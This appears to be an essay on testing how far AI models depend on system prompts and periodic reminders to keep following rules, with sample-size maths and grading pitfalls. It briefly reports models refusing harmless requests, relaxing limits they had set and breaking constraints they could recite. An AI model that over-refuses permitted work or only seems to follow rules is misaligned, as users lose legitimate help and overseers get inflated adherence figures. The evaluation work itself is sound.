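On single requests, Fable 5.1 did worst of the four models without the system prompt and practically tied for best with it. This real comparison shows the same pattern as products A and B, with smaller differences. The prompt had a much larger effect in long conversations, but the margins of error there are too wide to rank most of the models. The prompt also made Fable 5.1 slightly more likely to refuse harmless single requests. It refused none without the prompt and 0.34% with it.

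The comparison measures the effect of a system prompt, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the long_conversation_reminder could fire in the Claude.ai condition, so readers can't tell whether it was active or how much it contributed to the 94%. The omission matters because Anthropic's reviewers found that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, and the company lists keeping to such judgements in long conversations as something to improve.

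Publishing the score without a system prompt also lets outsiders check whether a weakness persists. Anthropic wrote in the Claude Mythos 5 card that updates to the Claude.ai system prompt had largely dealt with some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that it was working to address them in training for future releases. On the long conversations without a system prompt, Mythos 5 scored 54% and its successor 60%, each with a margin of 14 points. Reviewers noticed some improvements in the successor's replies, but the difference in scores is too small to show a clear improvement. Anthropic again adjusted the system prompt before launch. This fits the critics' worry that patches stay in place after a developer promises to replace them, though it doesn't show that the patch slowed the work on training. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 under the same two conditions, with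 and without a system prompt, so readers can follow both scores across releases.

OpenAI's practice varies from test to test. It ran its main safety benchmarks for GPT-6 Astra without system-level safeguards, and its workplace tests both with and without the confirmation policy. OpenAI also repeated its tests of ambiguous conversations about self-harm and violence with a safeguard that supplies safety information from other chats. It ran the tests for users under 18 with the age-specific protections in place. OpenAI states these conditions, but readers have to check them for each result.

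Zhang and colleagues want every benchmark score to come with a description of the harness. For comparing models, they would accept either one fixed harness or a design that deliberately varies the harness and reports how much this affects scores. They say Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, recommends mini-SWE-agent for such comparisons. A fixed harness makes scores comparable, but if it sends reminders, every score still includes their help. The harness description for an adherence test should therefore include the text of each reminder, what triggers it, how long it stays in the context and how often it fired during the test.

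### A test that covers both conditions

To measure the reminder gap, a tester runs each conversation twice with the same instructions, user messages and tasks, once with reminders and once without. The model's replies will differ between runs, and the gap includes the effects of those differences, because a reply that follows the rule serves as an example for later ones. To measure only a reminder's immediate effect, the tester can instead give both versions an identical history, including the model's earlier replies, and compare the next reply.

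*Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of when coding agents should stop or ask for help, uses a design that is useful for testing reminders that respond to events. The same monitor watches the agent in both conditions, but only one harness adds the monitor's messages to the context. The tester therefore knows when a reminder would have fired in the condition without reminders, and can compare what the agents did next. The tester has to score the transcripts separately to count lapses that the monitor missed.

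The test should measure adherence at several conversation lengths, because a reminder can raise adherence even when there has been no decay. Suppose adherence without reminders is 95% at turn 5 and 65% at turn 50, while with reminders it is 97% and 90%. The gap grows from 2 points to 25, so about 23 points of the later gap offset decay, and the other 2 were there almost from the start.

A test should also vary the interval between reminders and report adherence by the number of turns since the last one. In Leins and colleagues' persona experiment, much of the gain from a reminder seemed to disappear within the next interval. If adherence were 95% one turn after a reminder, 85% after four turns and 70% after nine, a developer who wanted at least 85% would need a reminder every four turns. An average over a ten-turn schedule would hide this decline. Some conversations should continue well past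 the last reminder to show whether any of the benefit lasts.

The test should include some rules that no reminder mentions, such as a user's request in the third message to leave the payments folder alone. Adherence to these rules shows how well the product follows instructions that its designers didn't foresee. If it is lower with reminders than without, the reminders may be drawing the model's attention away from these rules.

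Finally, the tester should score what the agent does during the task, and not just whether it can restate the rule, since Kruthof's models could recite constraints they were breaking. Even counting actions can overstate adherence. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, agents ran a command within two turns of 90–97% of the user-message reminders that followed edits on one benchmark, but their checks differed in how much they covered. If the rule is to run the full test suite, running only one test should count as a lapse.

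### How many conversations the test needs

Suppose each conversation ends in a pass or a fail, for example according to whether the agent followed the rule at the last opportunity. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of conversations needed in each condition is about

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

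Distinguishing adherence rates of 95% and 90% with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025, or about 430, trials per condition. Liu and Han found that task scores require a similar sample size. With 445 tasks, they could detect a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time, while with 45 tasks they would have detected a 12-point difference only about half the time.

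Smaller gaps take far more conversations to detect. About 20 conversations per condition would be enough to detect product A's fall from 96% to 62%, but product B's fall from 93% to 90% would take about 1,350. A small pilot can therefore detect heavy dependence on reminders but can't establish that a product hardly needs them.

Running the same conversations with and without reminders can reduce the number of conversations needed. If no conversation went worse with reminders than without, about 155 pairs would be enough to distinguish 95% adherence from 90%. Pairing would not reduce the number if a conversation's result in one condition did not help predict its result in the other.

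The tester has to count conversations, not turns. Nine conversations of 50 turns contain 450 turns, but these are far from independent, because a model that has broken a rule once is more likely to break it again. Kutomanov cites a study by Miller on a similar problem, where several test questions share the same text. Ignoring the connection between the questions made the standard error up to three times too small. A tester would need nine times as much data to make up for an error that large.

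If the tester scores every turn and averages the results within each conversation, fewer than 430 conversations may be enough, because these averages vary less than a single pass or fail. The sample-size calculation should then use the variance of these averages across conversations. Each conversation length and reminder interval that the tester wants to compare separately needs its own sample.

### Where the comparison can mislead

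A test that is too easy will show almost no difference between adherence with and without reminders. If a model follows a rule 99% of the time over ten turns without reminders, adding them can raise adherence by at most one percentage point, even if they would help more over a hundred turns. Testers should lengthen the conversations or add rules until the model sometimes fails without reminders. Even a model that makes no errors in 430 conversations could have a true failure rate as high as 0.7%.

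Removing reminders can also lower adherence for reasons other than decay. Developers who tuned a prompt with reminders switched on may have shortened a rule in the system prompt because the reminder stated it in full. Without the reminder, the model gets a vaguer instruction. Removing error messages and other reminders with new information also takes away facts that the model needs. To measure instruction decay, testers should remove only reminders of rules that the original prompt states in full.

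*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that removing a component measures its contribution only if everything else stays the same, and only for that configuration. Rewriting the prompt when removing the reminders therefore confounds the comparison, but leaving it unchanged may underrate the model. Testers should run both versions. The unchanged prompt shows what would happen if the reminders failed, and a prompt tuned for use without them shows how well the model could do in a harness designed that way. The tuning should use conversations that are not in the test.

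Lenient grading can hide both decay and the benefit of reminders. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) gave models writing tasks with up to ten rules that a program can check, such as including a keyword or avoiding commas, and compared the program's results with GPT-4o's judgments.

| Number of rules | Replies that followed every rule, by program | By GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
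| Five | 57.4% | 81.5% |
| Ten | 21.3% | 65.7% |

The judge's scores were too high in both cases and understated the decline. Going from five rules to ten lowered the score by 36 points by the program's count and 16 by the judge's. If the models followed each rule independently, adherence per rule would have fallen from about 89% to 86% based on the program's results, but stayed at 96% based on the judge's. A tester who relied on the judge would conclude that the extra rules did not affect how well the models followed each one.

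The same error would make the gap between adherence with and without reminders look smaller. Suppose true adherence is 95% with reminders and 60% without, and the judge catches only 30% of violations. Measured adherence would be 98.5% and 88%, so a gap of 35 points would appear to be about 10. Harada and colleagues tested single prompts and used a 2024 model as the judge. Newer judges may do better, but testers need to check whether they do.

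A program should score every rule it can check. Rules about tone or judgement need a person or another model to grade them. If a model does the grading, people should also grade a sample from each condition to see how many violations the model misses. The tester should remove the reminders from the transcripts before anyone grades them, because a grader who sees a reminder just before a reply may judge that reply more strictly or more generously.
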